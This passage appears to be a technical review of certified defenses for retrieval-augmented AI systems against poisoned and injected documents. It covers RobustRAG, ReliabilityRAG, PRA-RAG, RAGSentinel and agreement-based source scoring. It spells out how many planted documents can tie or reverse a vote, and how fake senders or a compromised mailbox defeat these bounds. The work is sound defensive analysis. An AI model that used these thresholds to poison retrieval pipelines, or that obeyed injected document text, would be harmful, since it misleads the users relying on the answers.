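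Suppose the question is whether the delivery is in dispute, and seven of the ten documents lead to "yes" and three to "no". If an attacker replaces one of the seven, the vote is 6 to 4 and the answer stands. Replacing two can force a 5–5 tie, and replacing three can reverse the result. If the attacker adds documents instead, each one changes the lead by only one vote, so a tie takes four. These limits hold even if the planted text completely controls the model that reads it. They guarantee a stable answer, but that answer is correct only if the honest documents support the right one.

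Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, such as "disputed" and "the warehouse has complained". RobustRAG's keyword method extracts the distinct keywords from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so each document can add at most one to any keyword's count. It then prompts the model to answer using the frequent keywords, without the documents.

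To certify a result, Xiang and colleagues start with the honest documents and sort the keywords into three groups. Some are so frequent that they are always kept, and some are so rare that they are dropped whatever the attacker does. The attacker can determine whether those in between are kept. The procedure runs the model on every combination the attacker could cause and records the worst answer. If the middle group has more than about 15 keywords, the procedure doesn't certify the result.

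A second method combines the answers while the model writes. It adds up the next-token probabilities from all the separate contexts and picks the token with the highest total if its lead is large enough. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would write without any documents.

With one malicious document in ten, RobustRAG was certified to answer 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions correctly, whatever that document contained. Without an attack, it answered 78% to 81% of the multiple-choice questions and 53% to 71% of the short-answer questions correctly. In one set of actual attacks on short-answer questions, the keyword method was right 72% of the time, although its certified accuracy was only 38%. The certified figure may be lower than it needs to be, or there may be stronger attacks that nobody tried. When five of the ten documents were malicious,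 the certified accuracy was zero.

Computing the certificate requires the honest documents and the correct answer, so it describes performance on a test set. For a live question, a company using a simple vote can use the tally to bound how the honest documents voted. If the count is 7 to 3 and at most one document is malicious, the honest documents favored the winner by at least 6 to 3.

### Certificates after RobustRAG

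Keywords lose much of what a long answer contains. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the chosen documents together.

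ReliabilityRAG produced much better long answers than RobustRAG. On a biography-writing task with GPT-4o mini and one injected document in ten, it scored 78 to 79 out of 100, against 60 to 61 for RobustRAG. But a malicious document that gets into the set ReliabilityRAG chooses can influence the final summary as much as it could without a defense. A slanted document might get in easily, since a true statement about earlier late payments doesn't contradict the other documents.

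Shen and colleagues prove that the chosen set is very likely to be clean if attackers control at most a fifth of the documents, there are enough documents, and the contradiction checker rarely errs. When two of ten documents are malicious, the theorem requires the checker to report a false contradiction between honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. The checker they used was wrong on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure a slightly different kind of error, but they suggest the theorem's conditions may not hold for ten documents. With a perfect checker, the method finds exactly the honest documents whenever they are in the majority.

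Two systems from 2026 compare documents by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves eight documents and computes an embedding for each of the 56 possible groups of three. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of these embeddings and gives the model a weighted average of the documents in the central group. The method requires most groups to be free of poisoned documents. One poisoned document leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee for this setup covers only one poisoned document.

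Tan and colleagues certify a limit on how far the averaged embedding can turn. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the average limit under one attack was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. At 90 degrees, the usual measure of similarity is zero, so this limit permits a large change in meaning. It also doesn't directly limit changes to the answer, since "the delivery is disputed" and "the delivery is not disputed" can have similar embeddings. In tests with 20% of documents poisoned, attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time. Tan and colleagues designed the method for false facts, not injected instructions.

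*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to measure how each document changes the internal representation of the question. It discards outliers and keeps at most half of the documents. A theorem guarantees that the kept set is clean if honest documents are in the majority, closely resemble one another and are all separated from the poisoned ones by a large enough gap. A defender cannot check the gap without already knowing which documents are poisoned.

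When one document in ten was poisoned, attacks on RAGSentinel succeeded at most 11% of the time. When four were poisoned, wrong answers began to outnumber right ones, even though the six honest documents were still a majority. The gap must therefore have failed. Attackers who knew the method did only slightly better than those who didn't, but they had no access to the separate model.

### Scoring sources by agreement

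*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) considers authors who want AI search summaries to include their pages. To score a source, the system summarizes the other sources, splits that summary into single claims, and uses a model to check whether each source supports or contradicts each claim. The claims used to test a source therefore do not come from that source. The system drops sources that score below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest.

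Counting agreements alone would reward a source that supports everything. The score therefore subtracts how often two sources agree when the system compares their stances on different claims. A source that always answers "yes" agrees equally often in both comparisons and scores zero. If every source takes a stance on every claim, the expected score is

2π(1 − π) · η · η̄.

Here π is the share of claims that are true. The source's informativeness η is its chance of supporting a true claim minus its chance of supporting a false one, and η̄ is the average for the other sources. With π = 0.5, η = 0.8 and η̄ = 0.6, the score is 0.24. If the source reversed all its stances, it would score −0.24.

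The proof assumes that claims are independent, that sources make independent errors and that the other sources are informative on average. It shows that honesty maximizes the expected score, but a small lie lowers that score only slightly. If the source reversed its stance on 5% of claims, its expected score would fall from 0.24 to 0.216, still far above the threshold of 0.06 used in the tests. An otherwise accurate supplier email with one false account number would pass. The strongest guarantee doesn't cover such small deviations, and it requires many claims even for large ones. With the figures above, it takes about 1,700 claims to ensure that an author who reverses half of them gains at most 1% of the value of being included.

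On Natural Questions, the system's answers were correct 72.3% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary summary and 38.6% for one that kept only majority claims. Each question came with seven sources, including one with false claims and one that contained an injection. But the four reliable sources were paraphrases of the same reference answer, so they agreed more than independently written sources would. The researchers also added four sources that contradicted every claim, and these scored close to zero. Fake sources that all made the same false claim would be a harder test.

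### Pricing influence over an evaluation

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies advisers who are paid according to how good their advice turns out to be. The advice should influence the decision, but an adviser who can also influence the later evaluation can get paid for bad advice. The paper's remedy, settlement factorization, bases the evaluation on evidence outside the adviser's own report. For example, the company could judge a supplier's honesty from delivery records instead of a model's summary of the supplier's emails. It could also use such evaluations to score each source's reputation.

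Some influence usually remains. Let κ be the largest total variation distance between the actual evaluation and one that ignores the adviser's report, given the decision. Let L be the most that the evaluation can change the payment, and γ the amount by which honesty pays better than lying when κ is zero. Leakage reduces that advantage by at most 2Lκ. If the adviser can also gain up to D from the decision itself, honesty remains the best choice when

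γ > D + 2Lκ.

Suppose the payment can vary by $1,000, honesty is worth an extra $100 and κ is 2%. The leakage costs at most $40, so honesty is still the best choice if the adviser would gain less than $60 from the decision. Higher payments increase γ and L together, so they can outweigh a fixed D but cannot compensate for leakage if γ/L is below 2κ. With the same γ/L and κ, payments would have to vary by more than $800,000 to outweigh a $48,000 fraud.

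Della Penna notes that a differentially private evaluator limits κ by design. But at ε = 0.5, κ could still reach 24.5%, in which case honesty would have to be worth almost half of the payment range. Random audits that ignore the adviser's report reduce the leakage in proportion to their frequency.

Unlike Trident's influence budget, this one does not limit how much the adviser can influence the decision. It assumes that the adviser cares about the payment and that the institution can identify the adviser. It does not prevent advisers from colluding or entering under several names, and it offers little protection against a thief who plans to disappear after one transfer.

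### One sender, many fakes and scattered facts

If each of ten emails from the supplier's mailbox counts as one vote, an attacker with access to that mailbox can win 10 to 0. Grouping the emails by sender reduces them to one vote, but the attacker can still win because the thread has no votes from other senders.

The ratio bound has the same problem. The earlier summary reports a change 99% of the time when the emails contain one and 1% of the time when they don't. Allowing that difference requires an ε of at least 4.6, which also lets an attacker whose email is in the mailbox multiply the probability of a reported change by 99.

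These limits also apply to an honest source, even when it is the only one that contains a piece of information. If only the warehouse's note mentions the dispute, and the summary reports the dispute 90% of the time with the note, a bound of ε = 0.5 means the summary must also report a dispute at least 55% of the time without it. DP-Fusion can give each source its own cap, so a designer could allow the warehouse more influence, but that requires a reason to trust the warehouse.

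RobustRAG's keyword method can drop the complaint even without an attack. At its default settings for short answers, if all ten documents produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of them, and the complaint appears in only one. If the other nine documents lead to "I don't know", the minimum falls and the method keeps the complaint. It would then also keep a false statement planted in one of those nine documents.

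An attacker who can publish five of the ten documents can tie any majority vote, and ten fake documents make the ratio bound at ε = 0.5 useless for a 1% baseline. This is harder on the web, where each fake page must rank highly in search results, but a shared mailbox or an open comment page has no such barrier. Agreement scores can also penalize honest sources. With π = 0.5, three honest sources at η = 0.8 and five fakes at −0.8, each honest source has an expected score of −0.14, and the system would probably remove it.

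Processing documents separately also fails when the answer is spread over several of them. If the supplier's invoice is for 500 units and the warehouse's note records 450, neither document alone shows a discrepancy. Quan and colleagues tested RobustRAG on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The table gives accuracy without any attack.

| Model | Natural Questions, no defense | Natural Questions, RobustRAG | HotpotQA, no defense | HotpotQA, RobustRAG |
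|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 64% | 73% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 67% | 76% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 55% |

RobustRAG can put several documents in each context, but one malicious document corrupts the whole group's answer. With groups of three, ten documents give only four votes, and the invoice and the note must still be in the same group to produce the correct answer. Using each of the 45 pairs as a group would put them together once, so the correct answer would get one vote out of 45.

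Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones. One question could cover how many units the supplier billed and another how many the warehouse received, and ordinary software could subtract one answer from the other. Each number would then come from a single source, so no other documents could outvote a false one.
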